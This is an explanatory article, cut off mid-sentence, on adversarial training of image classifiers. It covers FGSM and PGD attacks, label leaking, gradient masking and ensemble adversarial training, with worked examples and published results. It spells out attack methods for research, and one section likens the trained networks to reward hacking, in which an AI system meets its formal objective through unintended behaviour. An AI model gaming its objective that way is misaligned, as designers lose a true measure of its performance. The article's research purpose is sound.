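# Adversarial training and its limits: why networks trained on adversarial examples can still be fooled by simple attacks

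## What is adversarial training, and what is it meant to stop?

Adversarial training is meant to make a machine-learning model harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a model gets them wrong. During training, an attack algorithm alters some or all of the inputs so that the model tends to get them wrong, and the model learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too faint for a person to see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists adversarial training among the most promising defences, alongside methods that certify or formally verify a model's output, and notes that it tends to lower accuracy.

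### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each grey pixel or three for each coloured one, usually on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). From these numbers it calculates a score for each of the classes it can predict, such as "panda" or "gibbon", and it predicts the class with the highest score. The calculation depends on the classifier's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts.

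The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, measures how wrong a prediction is, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, turns the network's scores into probabilities and takes $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the correct class. This loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls toward 0. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, the rate at which it changes with each parameter, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

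An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the input instead. The resulting gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, has one entry per input value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, can also compute this one with little computation. Most of the attacks in this literature start from it.

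### The discovery of adversarial examples

According to NIST, researchers had shown by 2004 that spammers could evade linear spam filters. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found a similar weakness in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser, which worked on every image they tried. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them as ostriches, even though they looked the same as the originals.

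Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do, because the direction of a change matters far more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with about one-sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

Adversarial examples can also transfer from one network to another. In one experiment, perturbations computed on a small digit classifier caused a 20.3% error rate on a second classifier with a different number of units, although the second classifier made no errors under somewhat larger random noise. Some examples also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data.

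Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) independently developed gradient-based attacks through work on computer security, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Deleting content can break a PDF, so they let the attacker only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear detector. According to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), their paper was also the first to show that non-linear malware detectors were vulnerable to such attacks.

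### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

With no limit on the change, the problem is trivial, since an attacker could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, small enough that the correct label should stay the same. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the input values, the budget caps its size under one of three norms:

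- the L-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single value;
- the L2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is ordinary straight-line distance;
- the L1 norm, $\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$, is the total of all the changes.

The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. Shifting all 784 pixels of a small digit image by 0.1 each is a change of 0.1 in L-infinity, 2.8 in L2 and 78.4 in L1. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in all three. So an attacker limited to 0.1 in L-infinity can change every pixel slightly but can't turn even one from black to white. Biggio and colleagues used L1 because it counts added keywords. Work on adversarial training mostly uses L-infinity.

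A threat model states which changes an attacker is allowed to make, known as the budget, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's own parameters and gradients. Few real attackers have these, but NIST explains that studying white-box attacks tests a system against the worst-case adversary. A black-box attack doesn't use the parameters, and an attacker can mount one in two ways.

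In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a different model, called the surrogate, and then uses them on the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many trial inputs and adjusts them based on its outputs. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) test models with a query method called Square Attack and allow it up to 5,000 queries. Attackers can also combine the two approaches. Biggio and colleagues trained a surrogate on only 100 files, using the target's classifications as labels, and evaded detection almost as often as they did with full knowledge of the target.

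### Two standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs one gradient and takes one step:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every input value moves up or down by the full $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. With this method, a change of 0.007 per value made a Google network confidently label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, an example that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls "now famous".

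Why should so small a change do so much? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with a linear model, and a worked case makes the point. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the products to get a score. The attacker has $\epsilon = 0.1$ and wants the score to rise. FGSM adds 0.1 to each input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.1 from each input with a negative one. Every input then contributes 0.001 in the same direction, and the score moves by

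$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1 = 0.1 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

although no input has moved by more than 0.1. (To lower the score, reverse the signs.) Had the attacker picked the signs at random, the contributions would mostly have cancelled, leaving a typical shift of about 0.03. With 10 inputs in place of 1,000, even the best attack would manage only 0.01. The damage grows with the number of inputs while the largest single change stays fixed, and images have a great many inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on a linear classifier that told threes from sevens, its error rate went from 1.6% to 99%.

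For a linear model, no change within the budget does more harm than the one FGSM finds. For a deep network, FGSM relies on the assumption that the network behaves almost linearly across the whole budget, which is doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many distinct linear pieces, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. FGSM still fools ordinary networks very often, but it may not find the worst perturbation.

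Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which pulls the result back inside the budget. Under the L-infinity norm, the projection clips any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can run it several times from different starting points. In one experiment, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack for 40 steps of size 0.01 within a budget of 0.3.

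Both attacks remain in use. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applies PGD to models that handle images and text together, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats FGSM as a minimum test that a model must pass to be seriously considered robust.

### Datasets and the two kinds of accuracy

Three image datasets recur throughout this research. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels. Its usual L-infinity budget is 0.3, which is plainly visible but leaves the digits readable because nearly all their pixels are either ink or blank paper. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and its usual budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes, and its budgets run from 4/255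 to about 16/255.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two can differ greatly. An ordinary MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 99.2% but a robust accuracy of 6.4% against FGSM with a budget of 0.3.

Robust accuracy is ideally the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, note that computing this exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Testers run attacks instead, which give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model fails on that input, but an attack that finds none may have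 missed one.

An early attack by Biggio and colleagues on neural networks that detect malicious PDFs stalled soon after it began, because the gradient was almost zero over large regions. This made the networks seem much more robust than the other detectors they tested. When they added a term that drew the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, the attack got past the networks far more often. Croce and Hein later showed that such overestimates of robustness were common. They assembled AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks (two improved versions of PGD, one that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack), and ran it on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in nearly every case, and more than 10% lower for 13 models.

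### Training as a contest

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples. They kept a constantly refreshed pool of them, mixed it into the MNIST training data, and got the error on ordinary digits below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with a conventional penalty on large weights. But each example required a slow optimisation of its own. FGSM removed that obstacle, and Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the loss on the clean input and the loss on its FGSM version, recomputing the perturbation as the parameters changed:

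$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, L\left(\theta,\; x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\right)$$

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, adversarial training reduced one type of network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes of the same size reduced it only to 86.2%.

Mądry and colleagues put the goal behind such methods into a single formula, the min-max objective:

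$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause for a given input, and the attacker tries to find it. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over the data. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses parameters that make this average as low as possible. If the average fell almost to zero, the network would resist essentially every perturbation the threat model allows, whatever method the attacker used.

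For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the inner maximum exactly. The worst perturbation reduces the margin, which is the distance of the score from the decision threshold on the correct side, by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the classifier resists the attack only if the original margin is greater than 1.0.

Deep networks have no such shortcut, so every practical method of adversarial training uses an attack to approximate the inner maximum. For each batch of images, the program runs the attack against the current parameters, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, implies that these updates reduce the worst-case loss if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth enough. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition strictly holds for these networks,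 and their evidence that the procedure still works is experimental.

The defence therefore depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Any attack yields a loss at or below the true maximum, and training lowers the loss on the examples that the attack finds. That loss can fall because the network has come to resist perturbations, or because the attack no longer finds the harmful ones. Strong attacks also require more computation. Seven steps of PGD add seven gradient computations to every update, while FGSM adds one. Early work at the scale of ImageNet used single-step attacks such as FGSM, and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that the resulting networks had learned to make the training attack weak while remaining easy to fool.

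## Why did the first adversarially trained networks look safer than they were?

Researchers mostly tested the early networks with single-step attacks computed from the networks' own gradients. Training had weakened these attacks, but an attacker could still find adversarial examples by using another network's gradient, or by taking one random step before using the target network's gradient.

### Handwritten digits, 2014

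Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples to improve both accuracy on ordinary digits and resistance to attack, and both improved somewhat. Their MNIST network's error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version averaged 0.782% over five runs. That was the best published result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though it was statistically indistinguishable from the previous best of 0.79%.

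The network also resisted FGSM far better than before, but its confidence on the examples it still misclassified was high, averaging 81.4%. FGSM examples computed on an ordinary network of the same kind caused an error rate of 19.6%, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples computed on the adversarially trained network itself. This was odd, because an attacker who knows a network's parameters would normally expect to do better than one who doesn't. The gap was small, though, and Goodfellow and colleagues treated the transfer results as further evidence of robustness.

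### ImageNet, 2016

Two years later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, using a Google image classifier called Inception v3. Their preferred attack was a single-step variant of FGSM. Instead of pushing the image away from its correct label, it pushes the image towards $y_{LL}$, the class that the network considers least likely:

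$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\right)$$

In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions and gave those a weight of 0.3 in the loss. They also drew each image's budget at random, up to 16/255, because networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget.

With a budget of 16/255, the attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 78.4% to 29.5%. The adversarially trained network scored 77.6% on clean images and 73.9% under attack, so it seemed nearly immune, and its clean accuracy was less than one percentage point below the ordinary network's. A deeper version scored slightly higher both on clean images and under attack.

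Kurakin and colleagues reported that adversarial training gave their network little or no protection against multi-step attacks. When they repeated the least-likely-class step many times within the same budget, its accuracy fell to 1.5%, against 0.7% for the ordinary network. Under a multi-step version of FGSM, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network, at 23.2% against 25.9%. They also tried training on multi-step examples, but this added no robustness, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

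### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues avoided plain FGSM in training because its results were too good. A network they trained and tested with FGSM classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 88.7% of images altered with a budget of 8/255, so the attack made the images easier for the network to classify.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and its single step changes the image in a simple and predictable way, so a network can learn to recognise the perturbation and infer the label from it. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example computed with the true label but misclassifies one computed without it. The effect disappeared when they used an attack that ignores the true label or one that takes many steps. They recommended replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's own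 prediction.

They also went back to the MNIST classifier from 2014 and found that it had leaked labels, though at most 79 in a test set of 10,000. Nobody had noticed because adversarial examples caused far more errors than that.

Removing the true label from the attack may not solve the whole problem. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in networks whose training attack never used true labels. It offers a geometric explanation, based on the correlation between the gradient at an image and the gradients at altered versions of it. For some small perturbations this correlation was slightly negative, so moving further along the sign of the original gradient would lower the loss. If that is right, the network needs no hidden clue about the label, because the attack moves the image in the wrong direction.

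### The argument that outsiders couldn't get in

Weakness to white-box multi-step attacks might not matter much in practice if those attacks didn't transfer. Kurakin and colleagues tested how well different attacks transferred between four ordinarily trained networks. Of the FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255 that fooled one Inception v3 network, 56% also fooled a second copy trained from a different random start. For multi-step least-likely-class examples, the figure was only 13%. They thought this might be because multi-step attacks overfit to the parameters of the network they are computed on.

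They concluded from this that adversarial training gave some indirect protection against black-box attacks, because the trained network seemed to resist the single-step examples that an attacker without access to it could transfer from another network. Multi-step examples would fool it, but they rarely transferred.

The argument had a gap because neither experiment tested the trained network on single-step examples computed on an ordinary one. The evidence that the trained network resisted single-step examples came from examples computed on that same network, and the transfer rates were measured between ordinary networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had run the missing test on MNIST, and the small oddity appeared in their results.

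### Gradient masking

The problem may have been gradient masking, a term that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) had already used in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, explain the flaw with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier reports only "airplane" instead of "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image now leaves the output unchanged, so an attacker gets no useful gradient. But the classifier still mistakes the same images for cats, and a transfer attack from a smooth surrogate will often still succeed.

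Papernot and colleagues had run this kind of attack on adversarially trained MNIST networks. They trained a surrogate on the labels the target returned for inputs they chose. Against a target trained with a budget of 0.15, an attacker using 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time with FGSM examples computed on the target itself and 38.54% of the time with examples computed on the surrogate. Training with a budget of 0.3 seemed to solve the problem, lowering these rates to 0.91% and 1.31%. They concluded that training on small perturbations merely masks gradients, but that training on larger ones stops the black-box attack.

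In February 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that adversarial training accidentally performs a kind of gradient masking. They suspected that it flattened the model and removed the gradient. In an analysis published that May, Tramèr and colleagues agreed that masking occurred but found that flattening was not the cause.

### Two ways to get a low training loss

Single-step adversarial training replaces the inner maximum of the min-max objective with whatever the single-step attack finds. With FGSM, the training program minimises

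$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L\left(\theta,\; x^{\text{FGSM}}_\theta,\; y\right) \right], \qquad x^{\text{FGSM}}_\theta = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear twice. They determine how the network classifies the altered image, and they also determine the gradient that produced it. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for a sufficiently flexible network, this objective has at least two very different global minima. At one of them, the network is robust, and no permitted perturbation causes a high loss:

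$$L\left(\theta, x^{\text{FGSM}}_\theta, y\right) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx 0$$

The other, which they call degenerate, is a network on which the attack fails to find the harmful perturbations:

$$L\left(\theta, x^{\text{FGSM}}_\theta, y\right) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Training on examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) can reach the same low loss by making the network robust or by making FGSM produce weak attacks, so the objective doesn't favour the robust network. FGSM can produce weak attacks if the loss bends sharply near the image, because the slope at the image is then a poor guide to the loss further out. This can't happen with a linear classifier, because FGSM finds the worst perturbation of the allowed size exactly.

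How training reaches the degenerate minimum is less clear. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that the sign function's derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent can't account for how the attack will change when the parameters do. Each update treats the altered images as fixed, so none directly optimizes for a weaker attack. Tramèr and colleagues show that the degenerate minimum exists and that trained networks resemble it, but they don't show how training gets there. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) attributes the problem to overfitting early in training.

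### A one-dimensional example

A made-up case with a single input value shows how this can happen. Let the original input be 0 and the budget 1, so the attacker may move anywhere between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss follows straight lines through four points:

| Input | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 |

The loss at the original input, 0, is 0.5. If there are two classes, the network is right whenever the loss is below about 0.69, so it classifies the original correctly. The highest loss within the budget is 3, at the input 1, where the network gives the correct class a probability of only 5%.

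FGSM uses the slope of the loss at 0. Between −0.1 and 0.1 the loss falls by 0.2, so the slope is −1 and the attack moves left by the full budget, to −1. The loss there is 0.1, lower than at the start, so the "adversarial" input is easier to classify than the original, much as in label leaking. In training, this input would contribute almost nothing to the loss, even though a serious adversarial example lies in the other direction.

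Now suppose the attacker computes FGSM on another network, whose loss has no such dent and rises steadily to the right. That attack moves to 1, where the target's loss is 3. The target's slope is misleading only within a tenth of the distance on either side of the original, but FGSM measures the slope at the original.

### Measurements on Inception v3

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this pattern in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. They first compared the loss from the single-step attack with the highest loss they could find using a multi-step attack. Over 1,000 random test images, the single-step attack reached 19% of that highest loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. Both percentages are probably overestimates, since the true maximum loss may be higher. On Inception ResNet v2, the ratio was 17% without adversarial training and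 8% with it.

They also compared the directions of the single-step and multi-step perturbations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average fell from 0.13 on the ordinary network to 0.02 on the trained one. A single step on the trained network was therefore nearly perpendicular to the direction a stronger attack would take.

When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the trained network's loss around individual images, they saw sharp curvature close to the original, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss farther away. Goodfellow and Papernot had supposed that the loss became flat around each image, but that would have shrunk the gradient, and its average norm instead rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

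### Two simple attacks

If the gradient at the image is misleading, an attacker can take one from somewhere else. One option is to use another network. The other is to move a little way off before measuring the gradient, which is the idea behind R+FGSM:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\right)$$

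Here $z$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, one per input value, so the first step moves each value up or down by $\alpha$ at random. The second step moves each value by at most $\epsilon - \alpha$, which keeps the total change within $\epsilon$. The attack still needs only one gradient. Tramèr and colleagues set $\alpha$ to half of $\epsilon$.

On ImageNet, they tested both ideas with the least-likely-class attack and a budget of 16/256. These are the error rates they found, in per cent:

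| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| Single step, white-box | 69.6 | 26.6 | 50.7 | 21.4 |
| Single step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| Random step, then a single step, white-box | 80.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 37.5 |
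| Two gradient steps, white-box | 86.3 | 58.3 | 69.9 | 41.6 |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of images with no attack. The white-box single-step attack raises that error rate by only 4.6 percentage points. The same attack computed on Inception v4, a separate, undefended network, raises it by 14.3 points. Adding a random step before the white-box attack raises it by 42.8 points.

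The white-box attack is stronger than the transferred one against the ordinary networks, as expected, but weaker against the adversarially trained ones. An attacker who has the parameters can still use a transfer attack, so when the direct attack does worse, the gradient must be failing to lead it to adversarial examples that exist. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) counts it as a warning sign when attacks transferred from a similar model beat white-box attacks, or when attacks that don't use gradients beat those that do.

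Adversarial training seems to have weakened the attack itself, rather than just making the network resistant to its own adversarial examples and leaving it vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by using the trained network's examples to attack ordinary networks. Single-step examples from an ordinary Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, but those from the adversarially trained version gave it only 31.1%. Inception v4 had never trained on adversarial examples, so the lower error rate suggests that the examples themselves were weaker.

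Comparing the randomised attack with one that takes two gradient steps is more telling. Both end with a gradient step, but the randomised attack takes its first step in a random direction instead of following the gradient at the original image. On the ordinary Inception v3, following the gradient worked better, with an error rate of 86.3% against 80.0%. On the trained version, the random step worked better, by 64.8% to 58.3%, so the gradient at the image was a worse guide than a random direction. On the trained Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps remained slightly stronger, so the masking there seems to have been less severe.

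The one-dimensional example behaves the same way. Suppose R+FGSM takes a random first step of 0.5. Half the time it lands on 0.5, where the slope is positive, and the second step takes it to 1, where the loss reaches its maximum of 3. Otherwise it lands on −0.5, where the slope is also positive, and the second step takes it back to 0, where the loss is 0.5. The average loss is 1.75. An attack with two gradient steps of 0.5 always goes left first and then returns to 0, so it never achieves a loss above 0.5.

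The random step weakens the attack when the attacker lacks the network's parameters, because the examples transfer less well. Randomised examples made with Inception v4 gave the adversarially trained Inception v3 an error rate of 31.4%, compared with 36.3% for examples made without the random step.

Every attack in the table, including those that got around the masking, still caused fewer errors on the adversarially trained networks than on the ordinary ones. But the real improvement was much smaller than the original test suggested. Training lowered Inception v3's error rate by 43 percentage points in the white-box single-step test, but by only 7.5 points against attacks transferred from Inception v4.

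### The same failure on MNIST, and an exception

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the experiments on MNIST with four small architectures, labelled A to D, and a budget of 0.3. They used the network's predicted label in FGSM during training, so label leaking in the original sense can't explain the results. The table gives the ratio of FGSM loss to the loss from a strong multi-step attack, before and after adversarial training, followed by the trained networks' error rates. B* is architecture B without input dropout, which randomly blanks out some pixels during training.

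| Network | Loss ratio, before → after | FGSM, white-box | R+FGSM, white-box | Strongest transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% → 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B | 25% → 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B* | 23% → 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C | 25% → 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D | 49% → 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

Four of the five networks show the ImageNet pattern, with both simple attacks beating white-box FGSM. Network C gets under 4% of attacked digits wrong under white-box FGSM, but 29.3% wrong when the examples are made on another network. This also counts against the earlier conclusion by Papernot and colleagues that training with a budget of 0.3 stops black-box attacks. A difference in method may partly explain the conflicting results, since Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogates on the target's answers to queries, while Tramèr and colleagues trained theirs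 on the same data as the target.

Network B, which uses input dropout, is the exception. White-box FGSM was the strongest of the three attacks on it, and adding a random first step (R+FGSM) made no real difference. Without dropout (network B*), the error rate under R+FGSM rose from 11.1% to 40.6%. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that blanking out random pixels makes the training perturbations more varied, much as a random first step would. B also has a higher error rate than A, B* and C under plain FGSM, so anyone who ran only that test would have ranked a network without gradient masking below three that had it.

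Input dropout slowed training considerably and gave networks A, C and D only a marginal benefit. Dropout in the middle layers didn't help. Tramèr and colleagues didn't use input dropout in their ImageNet networks because earlier work had found that it substantially reduced accuracy on ImageNet. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* later reported that single-step training can match the robustness of multi-step training if dropout varies over time.

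Mądry and colleagues found the weakness independently on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks they trained on FGSM examples with large budgets overfitted to those examples, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. With smaller budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM found nearly the same examples as PGD, so training on FGSM examples was reasonable. Single-step training becomes riskier as the budget grows, and it can fail abruptly. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes robust accuracy dropping to zero partway through training, which it calls catastrophic overfitting.

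### A resemblance to reward hacking

Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores highly on its formal objective through behaviour that its designers didn't intend. The designers wanted a network that resists perturbations, but their formal objective was a low loss on examples produced by one particular attack, which the network can achieve just as well by making that attack weaker.

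*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) repeats the comparison and concludes from it that a defence may come to depend on gradient masking even when its designers try hard to avoid it. It also treats masking as a matter of degree. This fits the measurements above, where the single-step attack lost more than half of its relative strength on Inception v3 and nearly all of it on some MNIST networks.

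This kind of training uses the network's own gradients to create the attacks it must withstand. Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, generates some of the examples from other networks with fixed parameters.

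## Does borrowing adversarial examples from other networks fix it?

Training on adversarial examples borrowed from other networks, known as ensemble adversarial training, partly fixes the problem. On ImageNet, it reduced both gradient masking and the damage from transferred attacks, but an attacker with the network's parameters could still fool it easily. Other researchers tried defences in which several networks classify each image together, but most of these failed once someone designed an attack for the whole group.

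### The algorithm

Tramèr and colleagues begin with one or more pre-trained networks whose parameters stay fixed. For each batch of images, the training program does the following:

1. It picks a source at random, either one of the fixed networks or the network in training.
2. It uses the source's gradient to compute single-step adversarial versions of half the images. On ImageNet, it uses the least-likely-class attack.
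3. It replaces those images with the adversarial versions, keeps the correct labels, and updates the network in training.

They trained three ImageNet networks this way. The first, an Inception v3, used adversarial examples borrowed from two fixed networks, an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet (another widely used image classifier). The second, also an Inception v3, used examples from those two and from Inception ResNet v2. The third, an Inception ResNet v2, used examples from an ordinary Inception v3 and an ordinary Inception ResNet v2.

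Because the other networks are fixed, the program can compute their gradients once, before training starts. With two fixed networks, only about one batch in three needs a new attack gradient, so the average batch takes less computation than in ordinary single-step adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues did not compute the gradients in advance. They kept all the networks in memory, which forced them to use batches of 16 images instead of 32. Their Inception v3 networks needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the earlier adversarially trained one. They attributed the longer training to the smaller batches and the harder examples.

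### Why fixed networks discourage masking

When the attack comes from a fixed network with parameters $\theta_i$, the training loss is (with FGSM, for simplicity)

$$L\left(\theta,\; x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta_i, x, y)),\; y\right)$$

The parameters of the network being trained, $\theta$, now affect only how it responds to the attack. Changing $\theta$ cannot weaken these examples, so the loss on them falls only if the network classifies them better.

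In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, a small dent limited the network's own FGSM attack to a loss of 0.1, while an attack from a network without the dent produced a loss of 3 at the input 1. Suppose training uses equal numbers of adversarial examples from the network itself and from each of two fixed networks without the dent. The average adversarial loss is then (0.1 + 3 + 3)/3, or about 2.0. The dent no longer keeps the training loss low, so the network has to improve its answer at 1 to reduce it.

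Training still rewards gradient masking to some extent, because a third of the adversarial examples come from the network being trained. The method also depends on transfer, since learning to resist borrowed perturbations would achieve little if they didn't fool that network. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer well enough for borrowed ones to approximate the worst perturbation.

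Their measurements suggest that masking decreased. On the Inception v3 versions trained on examples borrowed from two and three networks, the single-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the highest loss they could find, compared with 7% after ordinary single-step training and 19% without any defence. For Inception ResNet v2, the figure rose from 8% to 14%, compared with 17% without any defence. Two gradient steps also became a stronger attack than a random step followed by a gradient step, as expected when the gradient at the image is informative.

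In another test, Tramèr and colleagues took 500 correctly classified images and searched around each one for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that followed the gradient to some extent and fooled the network. At the larger budgets, with ordinary single-step training, about 80% of images had no such perturbations, and most of the others had at least 90. With examples borrowed from other networks, only a small fraction of images had a large number of these perturbations.

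### What the theory guarantees

Tramèr and colleagues also derive a guarantee from domain adaptation, the study of how models trained on data from some sources perform on data from another. Here the training sources are attacks on the $k$ fixed networks, $\mathcal{A}_1, \dots, \mathcal{A}_k$, and the new source is a future attack, $\mathcal{A}^*$. For simplicity, they assume that the network trains only on borrowed examples. With probability at least $1-p$, every network $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ of networks that training could produce satisfies

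$$\left|\hat{R}(h, \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}) - R(h, \mathcal{A}^*)\right| \le \mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^*) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{H}) + O\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

On the left, $\hat{R}$ is the average loss on the $N$ training examples and $R$ is the expected loss under the future attack. The complexity term, $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{H})$, measures how easily networks of this class can fit random labels. Both this term and the final term shrink towards zero as $N$ grows.

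The discrepancy term doesn't shrink with more data, because it measures how much the future attack differs from the training attacks:

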